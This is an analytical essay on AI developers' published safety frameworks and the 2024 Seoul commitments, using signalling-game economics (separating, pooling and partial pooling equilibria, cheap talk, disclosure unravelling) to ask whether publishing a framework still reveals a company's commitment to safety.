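# Do Safety Frameworks Still Tell AI Developers Apart? Signalling and Pooling after the 2024 Seoul Commitments

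## Safety frameworks and how publishing one became standard

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out in advance how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its own models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Most of these companies are frontier developers, which build general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. Anthropic calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and by late 2025 twelve frameworks had been published. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois (Ziosi et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*).

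When only a handful of companies had a safety framework, observers could treat having one as some evidence of a company's commitment to safety, because writing one takes staff time and gives critics a text to hold against the company later. That inference gets weaker as more developers publish. Outsiders cannot see whether a developer is committed, meaning it would make real sacrifices to keep risk low, or uncommitted. If both kinds publish, publication does not help to tell them apart. What, if anything, a framework still shows depends partly on who has published one and under what pressure, and the record is less uniform than the phrase "nearly every developer" suggests.

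### What a framework contains

METR, the nonprofit research group that introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, compared the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine elements recur, though not every framework has all nine, and the central ones form a sequence.

A safety framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes something a model might be able to do that would make severe harm markedly more likely. Companies derive their thresholds from threat models, which are plausible paths from an AI model to a catastrophe. The most common involve a model helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, or automating AI research at the level of a human expert.

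The company then runs evaluations, which test how close a model has come to a threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps novices with a dangerous task, and tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen. Testers need to work hard to draw out everything a model can do, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe. Most of the frameworks therefore include some promise about how much effort the company will put into testing and when it will test, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment.

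If a model reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's restrictions. Others apply to the product that customers use, such as limits on access or measures that stop the model from giving dangerous help. Most of the developers promise to hold back deployment if the safeguards are not good enough, and most also promise to halt development. Such promises are called pause commitments.

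Together these steps make an "if-then" rule. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI will not deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it will apply security controls during development. A model reaches the next threshold, Critical, if, for example, an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model.

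The rule leaves much to OpenAI's judgement, because it sets no numbers for "meaningful" or "sufficiently" and OpenAI itself decides when a model meets the description. The wording may also change soon. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

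### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic had the only framework until December 2023, when OpenAI published a beta version of one. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. These dates come from a March 2026 copy of METR's list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. None of the three companies had a public deadline to meet, but Google DeepMind published in the same month as the Seoul summit, so only the first two frameworks clearly predate the summit's influence.

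On 21 May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. Samsung Electronics and Naver were from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute were from the United Arab Emirates. The other three were Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada and Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now better known as Z.ai. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit in the series, in France, according to the full text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

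In eight numbered paragraphs, the signatories agreed to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment, and to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They would explain how they planned to keep risks below those thresholds and what they would do if a model reached or passed one. They would keep investing in their ability to do this and assign internal staff and resources to it. They also promised to be open with the public about how they were carrying out these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments and academics play in checking their work.

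The strongest promise is in the fourth paragraph, where signatories agree to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. If no mitigation can keep the risk below those thresholds, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Read literally, this commits all sixteen signatories to pause in that case, and thirteen of them had no framework of their own at the time.

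The Seoul commitments are voluntary and set no penalty for a signatory that breaks them. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate, so a company that never wants to pause can set them too high for its models to reach. Signatories can also change their approach later if they explain the change in public. The commitments cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore argue that the promise about pausing does not yet apply to its models. It would find it harder to justify not publishing a framework, since that promise had a fixed date.

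Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government's page of the same title (2024) shows an addition to the list on 7 February 2025. The four are 01.AI and MiniMax, both Chinese, the American start-up Magic, and the chipmaker Nvidia, based on a comparison of the original sixteen with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of companies that have published safety frameworks.

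### The Paris deadline and the count since

Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025 and Microsoft on 8 February, just before the French summit opened in Paris on 10 February. A notice that METR posted around the deadline lists eight companies with published policies: the three early ones, plus Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, put the total at 12 or more, more than double the number at the start of the year. That implies that about five companies at most had a framework when 2025 began.

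The bunching of publications around the deadline affects what an observer can infer. Anthropic published in 2023, when no agreement required it to, though it may have hoped for some reward for going first. A company that publishes in the week its promise falls due shows that it can meet a deadline, or that it would rather not be named among those that missed it. Such a company may sincerely care about safety, but it could also publish on time with very little interest in it.

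Some companies published a framework without delivering everything they had promised. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen had not met every component of the Seoul commitments, and it named Meta, xAI and Mistral among them. METR nevertheless lists Meta and xAI among the companies with a framework, because it indexes documents and does not endorse their contents, whereas The Midas Project compared them with what the companies had signed. The number of published frameworks therefore does not measure how many firms kept their Seoul commitments.

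METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which the nonprofit SaferAI scores such documents, still covered twelve when it was revised in March 2026. Ten of the twelve came from the original sixteen signatories and two from the four that joined later.

| | Framework published | Related document only | Nothing published |
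|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) |
| Joined later | Magic, Nvidia | none | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The middle column shows that what counts as a safety framework is a matter of judgement. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. It does count Cohere's, which deals mainly with risks to business customers, such as insecure code and illegally discriminatory outputs. By METR's tally, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have no capability thresholds. The second of the Seoul paragraphs is about thresholds (although signatories could define them in terms other than capabilities), so a stricter reader might count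 nine full frameworks among the twenty signatories. The more generous count is twelve, which is still far from universal.

The total number of frameworks has not changed, but companies have kept revising them. METR's page lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4. Five date from 2026, starting with the February revision that loosened the company's pause commitment. Google DeepMind was on its third version by September 2025. Knowing that a company has a framework therefore gives an observer little information about its current commitments, even assuming the company intends to keep them.

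### Frontier developers without a framework

Counting signatories gives OpenAI the same weight as companies that few people would now place at the frontier. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, is a better guide to the leading developers. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, chose companies largely for the strength of their models and their continued investment in new ones. Using evidence up to 3 June 2026, the index found that five of the nine companies had a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had none.

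The split follows nationality exactly. The five developers that published frameworks all belong to American companies, and the other four are three Chinese firms and one French one. Every American firm in the index has published, so publication no longer distinguishes these firms from one another. It still distinguishes firms across the whole group, but the most visible difference is that those that published face different governments, customers and critics from those that did not. It would be a mistake to read this as a division between committed and uncommitted developers.

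Of the four developers without a published framework, Z.ai and Mistral signed at Seoul and had still not done what they promised sixteen months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed, so they have broken no promise by not publishing. The institute notes that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics", so the company's failure to publish fits its leadership's opinions. But Mistral has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories give the EU's AI Office an unredacted framework and publish a summary only where that is necessary. The AI Office may therefore have, or later receive, a framework from Mistral that is not public.

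A published framework may also not be fully implemented. In its entry on the Seoul commitments, the Future of Life Institute records Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. For Anthropic, it cites the company's own answer to a survey. The institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which is a large assumption when the question is whether a company means what it publishes.

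### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Chinese companies have made safety promises mostly through a separate channel. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached several of them before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. In December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic document, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced the document, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work.

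Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, and the two overlap considerably, with some identical language. Signatories of both promise to red-team their models (try to make them misbehave to find their weaknesses), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for safety. The Chinese companies went further on the security of data and critical infrastructure, and added a line on safety measures for open-source releases, where firms like DeepSeek are strong. They left out the central part of the Seoul document, the red lines that a model must not cross and the steps a company will take if one does. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

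This is a serious omission for outside observers, because without a threshold they have no point at which to check whether the company has kept its promise. Singer, writing two weeks before the Paris summit, hoped that more Chinese firms would sign the Seoul commitments there and publish frameworks alongside Western ones. 01.AI and MiniMax did sign the commitments, but METR lists both, with Zhipu, among the signatories that have not published a framework. An expert who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute dismissed the commitments signed by firms without a framework as "generic and used only as a reference".

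Chinese firms may have a reason for not publishing a framework that is unrelated to how much they care about safety. The state already imposes binding rules on generative AI, including a duty to report unlawful content and misuse by users to the authorities, so firms may see little point in giving the public further assurances. Those rules are a poor substitute for a framework, because they are about controlling information and have little to do with catastrophic risk. Z.ai, for example, has no framework, yet its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No one in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed it when the institute compiled its index.

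## Separating and pooling in signalling models

Someone trying to judge from a safety framework whether a company means what it says faces a problem that economists have modelled since the 1970s. They call an action a signal if an audience can see it and uses it to infer something it cannot see. Here the action is publishing a framework, and the hidden fact is the developer's type, committed or uncommitted. Whether publishing reveals the type depends on what each type gives up by doing it and on what the audience believes.

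### Spence's job market

The standard model comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). An employer cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be, but can see the applicant's education. In Spence's example, Group I workers are worth 1 to the employer and Group II workers are worth 2, regardless of education. An amount of education y costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2, counting effort as well as money.

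Suppose the employer believes that workers with education of at least y* are worth 2 and all others are worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Workers then choose either no education or exactly y*, because any other amount costs more without raising the wage. A Group I worker nets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so they choose none if y* is above 1. A Group II worker nets 1 without education and 2 − y*/2 with it, so they acquire it if y* is below 2. For any y* between 1 and 2, only the productive workers acquire education, and the employer's belief is correct. This is a separating equilibrium, in which nobody gains by switching and the types act differently, so a worker's action reveals their type.

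The same market can also settle into a pooling equilibrium, in which all types act alike and the action reveals nothing about them. Suppose half the workers belong to each group. The employer believes that workers with education below y* are worth 1, and that those at or above it are an even mix of both groups, worth 1.5 on average. Education then adds 0.5 to the wage, and everyone acquires it as long as y* is below 0.5. Spence concluded that "there can be stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". Applicants keep acquiring education because anyone who stopped would get the lower wage.

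Separation therefore requires the signal to cost the less productive workers more, but Spence pointed out that this is not enough. If education came only in lumps of one or three units, three units would cost the more productive workers more than they would gain in wages, and one unit would not reliably deter the less productive workers. The more productive workers could not then use education to distinguish themselves, even though it costs them less.

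### Developers as senders

In the case of safety frameworks, developers send the signal, and customers, staff, investors and governments are the audience. Let V be the value to a developer of an audience that is certain of its commitment, compared with one that is certain it has none. This value might come from contracts, recruits or lighter regulation. If the audience puts the probability of commitment at p, the developer gets pV. A framework costs a committed developer c_C and an uncommitted one c_U. c_U could be much larger than c_C, because a committed developer would do most of the testing and add most of the safeguards anyway.

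If only committed developers publish, a committed developer gains V − c_C by publishing, and an uncommitted one would gain V − c_U by copying it. The types separate if the first quantity is at least zero and the second is at most zero, which gives

c_C ≤ V ≤ c_U.

This is Spence's condition in different notation. The same inequality appears in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026), in a version of the job market model that has both a separating and a pooling equilibrium when the inequality holds. Meeting the condition makes separation possible, but the audience's beliefs can still sustain pooling.

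Suppose V = 10 and the audience knows that 40% of developers are committed. This 40% is the audience's prior, its belief before it sees any signal. If a framework costs committed developers 2 and uncommitted developers 12, the committed developers publish and net 8. An uncommitted developer would net −2 by publishing, so it stays silent and gets 0. The audience's posterior, its belief after seeing the signal, is 100% for developers that publish and 0% for those that don't.

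Now suppose the audience checks only that a document exists, which any developer can produce at a cost of 1. If the audience still took publishers to be committed, an uncommitted developer could net 9 by publishing, so separation breaks down and everyone publishes. The audience's belief that a given developer is committed then stays at 40%, which is worth 4 to each developer, or 3 after the cost of writing. If the audience would take silence as a sign that a developer was uncommitted, publishing nothing would earn 0, so every developer keeps publishing.

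The developers would all be better off if none of them published, because each would then have the same 40% reputation, worth 4, without paying for the document. The example treats the document as pure waste, but writing a real framework may lead a company to test its models earlier or to assign someone responsibility for a risk. Spence allowed for education that is useful in itself, and noted that if it is useful enough relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily and it may stop working as a signal. The same could happen to a framework that helps any company organise its testing or satisfy a large customer.

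Outside pressure can have this effect too. A company that signed the Seoul commitments but publishes no framework has broken a promise and may be penalised for it. The demanding framework costs an uncommitted developer 12, so if everyone published it, such a developer would net 4 − 12 = −8. It would still publish if the penalty for silence were 8 or more. Enough pressure can therefore make even a demanding framework uninformative about type. That loss of information may be worth accepting, since uncommitted developers would then bear the costs of whatever the framework requires.

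### How a stricter promise breaks the pool

The pool in the example depends on how the audience would interpret silence. If the audience would give a silent developer a probability r of being committed, that developer's payoff would be 10r. The payoff from publishing is 3, so the pool holds only if r is 0.3 or less. If the audience thought silence uninformative, r would stay at 0.4 and no developer would publish. Because every developer in the pool publishes, the audience never observes silence and cannot correct its belief about what silence means.

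Signalling games tend to have many equilibria. *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) proposed restrictions on what an audience may reasonably believe after an unexpected move. The best known is the intuitive criterion, which Ray's lecture notes *Refinements of Sequential Equilibrium* (2006) explain with an example due to Kreps. A man is either surly or a wimp, and he chooses beer or quiche for breakfast while a stranger decides whether to fight him. The stranger wants to fight only wimps. The surly type prefers beer and the wimp prefers quiche, but either would give up his favourite breakfast to avoid a fight.

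In one equilibrium both types order quiche, and the stranger leaves quiche-eaters alone but would fight a beer drinker, believing the drinker is probably a wimp. This belief is hard to defend because the wimp already gets his favourite breakfast without a fight, so he could not gain from switching to beer however the stranger reacted, while the surly type could gain if the stranger did not fight him. A stranger who sees someone order beer should therefore conclude that he is surly and leave him alone, and then the surly type will order beer.

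The general rule first excludes every type that would do worse by sending an unexpected signal than by sticking with the equilibrium, even if the audience gave the response most favourable to that type. The equilibrium fails if some remaining type would gain by sending the signal, whatever reasonable response the audience made to the types that are left.

This reasoning applies to the pool of developers, each netting 3. Suppose a stricter promise would lower a committed developer's payoff by 3 and an uncommitted one's by 11. An uncommitted developer would get at most 10 − 11 = −1 from making it, which is worse than 3, so the audience should infer that any developer making it is committed. A committed developer therefore nets 10 − 3 = 7 by making the promise and leaving the pool. The others then either follow it or lose their reputation. Committed developers end up with 7 and uncommitted ones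 with 0, since the uncommitted no longer have a reason to publish the ordinary document.

Pooling therefore lasts only if no such promise exists or the audience cannot tell it from the ordinary document. In the second case, the audience would keep its belief at 40%, and a committed developer that made the stricter promise would net 4 − 3 = 1, less than it would get from the ordinary document. Outside raters might matter partly because they could help the audience tell the two apart. Some companies have tried stricter promises.

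Ray proves a stronger result for Spence's two-type model, where education can take any value. No pooling equilibrium satisfies the criterion, because a productive worker can always add just enough education that a less productive one would not gain by imitating. The only separating equilibrium that survives is the one with the least education. Developers' choices are less finely graded. They can promise to pause or not, and can let outsiders test a model or not, but there may be no suitable option between a vague document and a promise that could lose them the market. Spence's example in which education comes in lumps probably fits them better than the continuous version.

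High initial trust also sustains pooling. If the audience thought 90% of developers were committed, each would net 9 − 1 = 8 from the ordinary document. A committed developer would net only 7 from the stricter promise, so it would not make it. Pooling loses less information in this case, but the audience still could not identify the few uncommitted developers.

### Partial pooling

A stricter promise can also end pooling without fully separating the types. If it costs a committed developer 3 and an uncommitted one 8, an uncommitted developer has no reason to make the promise while pooling lasts, since it would net at most 2 instead of 3. Once the committed developers have made the promise, an uncommitted developer that doesn't make it gets 0, so it could gain up to 2 by copying them. Some uncommitted developers will do so, and the audience's belief in the promise will fall until copying is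 no longer worth the cost.

The copying stops when 10p = 8, so the audience ends up believing that someone who makes the promise is committed with probability 80%. For this to be accurate, one in six uncommitted developers must have copied it. This is partial pooling, in which the signal shifts the audience's belief without settling it. As long as all committed developers publish and the audience takes silence as a sign of being uncommitted, the cost to an uncommitted developer determines the result:

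| Cost of a framework to an uncommitted developer | Uncommitted developers that publish | Audience's belief that a publisher is committed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | all | 40% |
| 6 | 4 in 9 | 60% |
| 8 | 1 in 6 | 80% |
| 10 or more | none | 100% |

Between 4 and 10, the belief is c_U divided by V. How informative publication is therefore depends mainly on how much a framework would cost a company that did not mean it. The cost to committed developers matters much less, provided it is low enough for them to publish at all. With twelve frameworks among twenty signatories, partial pooling also looks closer to the record than complete pooling does. But in the model, every company that does not publish is uncommitted, which is too harsh if some of them have little to gain from publishing.

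### Promises that cost nothing

Cheap talk, a message that costs the sender nothing and doesn't bind it, is the limiting case in which c_C and c_U are both zero. Any sentence that helps a committed developer then helps an uncommitted one equally, so both write it, the audience's belief stays at 40%, and both get 4. The separation condition fails because V is above c_U.

Cheap talk can convey information if the two sides want partly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number the receiver needs but prefers a different response to it than the receiver does. In equilibrium the sender reports only which range the number lies in. According to the summary of the model in *The Confidence Game* (2026), the sender conveys less as the two sides' aims diverge, and eventually nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the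 original proof that the model's equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

Suppose a model's danger x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The public wants restrictions equal to x, and the developer, which knows x, wants them lower by 0.1. The developer cannot credibly report x exactly, because it would always understate it. It can credibly report "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.7. The public responds to "low" with restrictions of 0.35 and to "high" with 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.7 wants restrictions of 0.6, which is 0.25 from either response, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Developers with less dangerous models prefer to report "low", and those with more dangerous models prefer "high". If the developer wanted restrictions lower by 0.25 or more, no dividing line below 1 would work, and every report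 would be "low".

The public could learn something about a model's risks even from a costless framework, at least if the company wants roughly the restrictions the public wants. It would learn much less about the company's motives, because committed and uncommitted companies both want to look committed to safety and would both claim to be if asked.

Published frameworks fall between cheap talk and hard evidence. In the introduction to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik divides most theories of direct communication into cheap talk and models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Outsiders can check some statements in a framework, such as those about whether the company published a test report, but they can check a statement like "we will stop if the risk is too high" only if such a risk arises.

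### Costs that depend on keeping the promise

The numerical example set c_U at 12 without explaining where the cost comes from. It matters whether the company bears that cost when it writes the framework or only if it breaks it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) analyses this difference in a formal model of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and the adversary, which cannot tell which, may start a preventive war.

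A sunk cost is one that the sender bears whatever it does later. Patell and Guest prove that no sunk cost can separate the two types in their model. The aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding the war, since it can go on to dominate its rivals, so any sunk cost large enough to deter it would also deter the restrained state. A similar problem can arise among developers. The example assumed that both types value a good reputation at 10. If an uncommitted developer could use the resulting trust to avoid regulation and cut corners, the reputation might be worth 15 to it, and it would adopt the demanding framework even at a cost of 12. A glossy document and a well-staffed safety page are sunk costs, so they are weak evidence if the companies with the worst intentions have the most to gain from a good reputation.

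A sender ties its hands when it will lose something only if it breaks its word. Patell and Guest find that this does not separate the types in their basic model either, but that it can support a pool in which neither type misbehaves, so the adversary never learns which type it faces and does not need to. Both types make the promise, and the aggressive type also keeps it if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as dominance is worth. For safety frameworks, this means that a promise with a heavy penalty for breach could make developers safer while revealing nothing about their motives.

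The penalty would have to be very large, though. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a state's reputation would outweigh the gains from dominance, and a developer's promise to pause has a similar weakness. It takes effect when a model is unusually capable, which is probably when releasing the model would be most profitable. If the penalty for breaking the promise is small, and the company can revise the document when it becomes inconvenient, the document costs an uncommitted developer little more than the effort of writing it. The cost of 12 then falls towards 1, and pooling returns.

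A promise can also be useful because it is made before the facts are known. *Signaling with Commitment* (Boleslavsky and Shadmehr, 2025) models an organisation that handles valid and invalid grievances. Outsiders see only whether it dismisses a grievance or remedies it, and they may retaliate if they think it decided wrongly. The organisation would rather face retaliation than provide a remedy, so if it decides case by case, it dismisses everything. If it can bind itself to a procedure in advance, and outsiders start with moderate beliefs, it will remedy some valid grievances to make its dismissals more credible.

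The same argument applies to AI developers, with models in place of grievances and releases in place of dismissals. Suppose 80% of a developer's models are safe, and outsiders punish a release unless they are at least 90% sure that the model is safe. The developer can raise their confidence to 90% by binding itself to withhold just over half of its dangerous models. It gains from doing so if the punishment would reduce the value of a release by more than about a ninth. But once it has a dangerous model, it would rather release the model and be punished than withhold it. An if-then framework written before the tests resembles such a commitment only to the extent that the company cannot rewrite it afterwards.

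*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models promises in a race between developers. Before an interaction, the players can agree to act safely, and the agreement stands only if all of them accept it. The other player or an institution may sanction a player who agrees and then acts unsafely. A player who never agreed can act unsafely without a sanction, and the model counts this as "honest" unsafe behaviour. This is not a signalling model in Spence's sense, because the players choose strategies and have no hidden type to reveal. But it suggests that a company that would not keep a promise can be more honest by refusing to make it.

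### Signals of beneficence

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) appeared in May 2023, four months before the first safety framework, and applied signalling theory to AI companies. Beneficence signalling covers any way a developer can show others that its technology and methods are good for society. Examples include statements of ethical principles, agreement to independent audits and scores on fairness tests. Conduct that the company never meant as a message also counts, since audiences can draw conclusions from anything they see.

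Rosenstock starts from evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out, whether or not anyone has reasoned them through. A signal gets its meaning from the habits of senders and receivers, and that meaning can change. This gives a less sinister account of how a pool forms, because companies can copy a format that customers and governments reward without any company intending to deceive. The staff who write a framework may honestly describe what they intend, even if the document is little evidence of what the company will do under commercial pressure.

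In this account, the two most important properties of a signal are how hard it is to fake and how much it costs. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is hard to catch, because a slow gazelle cannot leap as high. Bright colours that warn predators of a poisonous frog are easier to fake, and harmless frogs have evolved them too. Cost can also discourage fakers, provided honest signallers can still bear it. Rosenstock treats cost and difficulty of faking as two ways of looking at the same thing. The separation condition covers both by requiring c_U to be high enough to keep imitators out and c_C to be low enough that a committed company can bear it and still compete.

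Rosenstock also explains how a signal can gradually lose its meaning. A shopkeeper who sells 2 kg of rice as 5 kg will soon lose customers, but one who sells by the "bushel" can make the bushel a little smaller each year. Safety frameworks use many similarly vague words, such as "meaningful" and "sufficiently" in OpenAI's. A company can weaken its practice while still complying with the wording, and outsiders, who know less than the company, will find this hard to notice. Rewarding the signal makes this worse. When officials in British-ruled India offered a bounty for dead cobras, people began to breed them. Rewarding companies for having a framework is likewise likely to produce more documents, but not necessarily more safety.

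Rosenstock thinks the usual question about voluntary commitments, how to make them credible, may be the wrong one, because every company wants to benefit from making commitments without having to follow through. It may be better to look for signs of trustworthiness in what a company does anyway, or in practices that are hard to fake, such as audits. This is a plausible reading of the models above, but Rosenstock offers a framework and doesn't test it on AI companies. Less trustworthy companies could also imitate the conduct of trustworthy ones if the audience started to reward it.

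Newer theory suggests that documents in particular are becoming easier to fake. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models job applicants who can use AI to improve their written applications. AI saves weaker applicants more effort, so it narrows the difference in effort that makes applications informative. A stronger applicant may then have to produce a much better application to stand out, and if that takes more effort than recognition is worth, all applicants can end up submitting the same application. The model also includes evidence that AI cannot produce for applicants, such as a supervised work trial, where stronger applicants have a larger advantage. Expanding capacity for such evidence can eliminate full pooling but leave partial pooling in place.

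The model is about applicants and AI providers, so it applies to safety frameworks only by analogy, but the analogy seems fair. A company that wants a framework today can read the twelve that others have published and have an AI system draft its own. A supervised test of an AI model is closer to the work trial, and a company with weak safeguards could not pass one just by writing a good document.

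### Two types, one audience, known costs

The numerical example makes the strong assumptions that there are only two types of developer and that a developer's type never changes. Real companies differ by degree, and Ray notes that with three or more types the intuitive criterion no longer removes all the extra equilibria, although stronger criteria do. A stricter promise might separate the most committed companies but leave the moderately and least committed pooled together.

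Type can also change. Patell and Guest consider a state that is restrained today but may become aggressive before it acquires powerful AI, because its leaders or their aims change. The adversary then holds back only if the probability of change is at most the cost of war divided by the loss it would suffer from aggression. Similarly, suppose a committed company has a 25% chance of becoming uncommitted before its promise matters, and that no company changes in the other direction. Even a perfectly separating framework then justifies only 75% confidence that the company will still be committed, and the reputation is worth 7.5 instead of 10. The types still separate at costs of 2 and 12, but the audience learns only the company's current type, which may differ from its type when it has to decide whether to pause.

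Assuming a single audience is also unrealistic. Suppose some of the people whose opinion matters to a developer read frameworks closely, and the rest check only that one exists. A committed developer that makes the stricter promise, at a cost of 3, gets full credit from the close readers and 40% credit from everyone else. It gains by leaving the pool if the close readers account for more than a third of the value of its reputation. One well-informed group, such as the researchers a company wants to hire, could therefore make frameworks somewhat informative again even if most customers never read them.

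Audiences also differ between countries, which affects how to interpret a company's silence. If the customers and government of a committed Chinese developer took no interest in frameworks, V might be 1 for that company, and it would not publish one even at a cost of 2. Spence's paper contains a closely related case in which men and women are equally able, but the employer can see an applicant's sex and judges each group by its own record. The two groups can then settle into different equilibria and stay there. The split by nationality among the leading AI developers could arise in the same way. Even if every country had the same share of committed companies, American companies could pool on publishing and the others on silence.

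Finally, the example assumes that the audience knows what a framework costs each type. If the audience thought a framework cost uncommitted developers 12 when the real cost was 1, it would believe that every developer that published one was committed, and it would be wrong about 60% of them. In Spence's job market, employers correct such mistakes because they learn how productive their workers are and adjust the wage for later applicants. Audiences of AI developers can correct their mistakes much less often. A company's promise to pause is tested only when a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards are not ready, and the company itself usually decides whether that has happened.

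Spence limited his model to markets where people signal too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Frontier developers are few, and they publish and revise their frameworks repeatedly, so reputation could replace some of the missing costs. *The Confidence Game* cites 1985 work by Sobel showing that a sender may be more honest over repeated encounters to build credibility. But Patell and Guest's aggressive state feigns restraint until it is strong enough to stop pretending, and an uncommitted developer could similarly keep every small promise until it faced one that was expensive to keep.

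## Models of outside raters and disclosure

An outside rater, meaning a body independent of the developers that grades their policies, practices or models, could undo pooling by helping the audience tell a demanding framework from an ordinary one. A rater is unnecessary when sellers can prove their quality for free, because nearly all of them will do so unprompted. Safety practices fall well short of that case, and the ways they fall short suggest what a rater would have to provide.

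### When silence gives a developer away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the result with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, but only the seller knows the exact number. The seller cannot lie but may be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they infer that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by stating the true number. This holds even for a monopolist who will never sell to the same buyers again.

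Economists call the process unravelling. Suppose developers' scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a developer's reputation equals the score the audience expects that developer to have. If every developer kept quiet, the audience would expect a score of 50 from each, so developers above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until every developer scoring above zero has a reason to publish.

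Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot misreport it. The result holds only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding data. This often fails for AI developers, because outsiders may not know which tests a company has run. If half the developers in the example had never taken the test, and the audience could not tell which ones, developers scoring below about 41 would stay silent and pass for untested ones.

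Disclosure also has to do developers almost no harm. Publishing details of a safety test can reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and the Seoul commitments let companies withhold information for both reasons. If publishing set a developer back 20 points on the same scale, every developer scoring below 40 would stay silent. A developer scoring exactly 40 would net 20 by publishing, which equals the average score of the silent developers.

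Outsiders cannot easily verify many claims about safety. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can easily check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is too vague. A promise to apply sufficient safeguards is closer to the doctor's claim. The developer's type is even harder to verify because it concerns future conduct.

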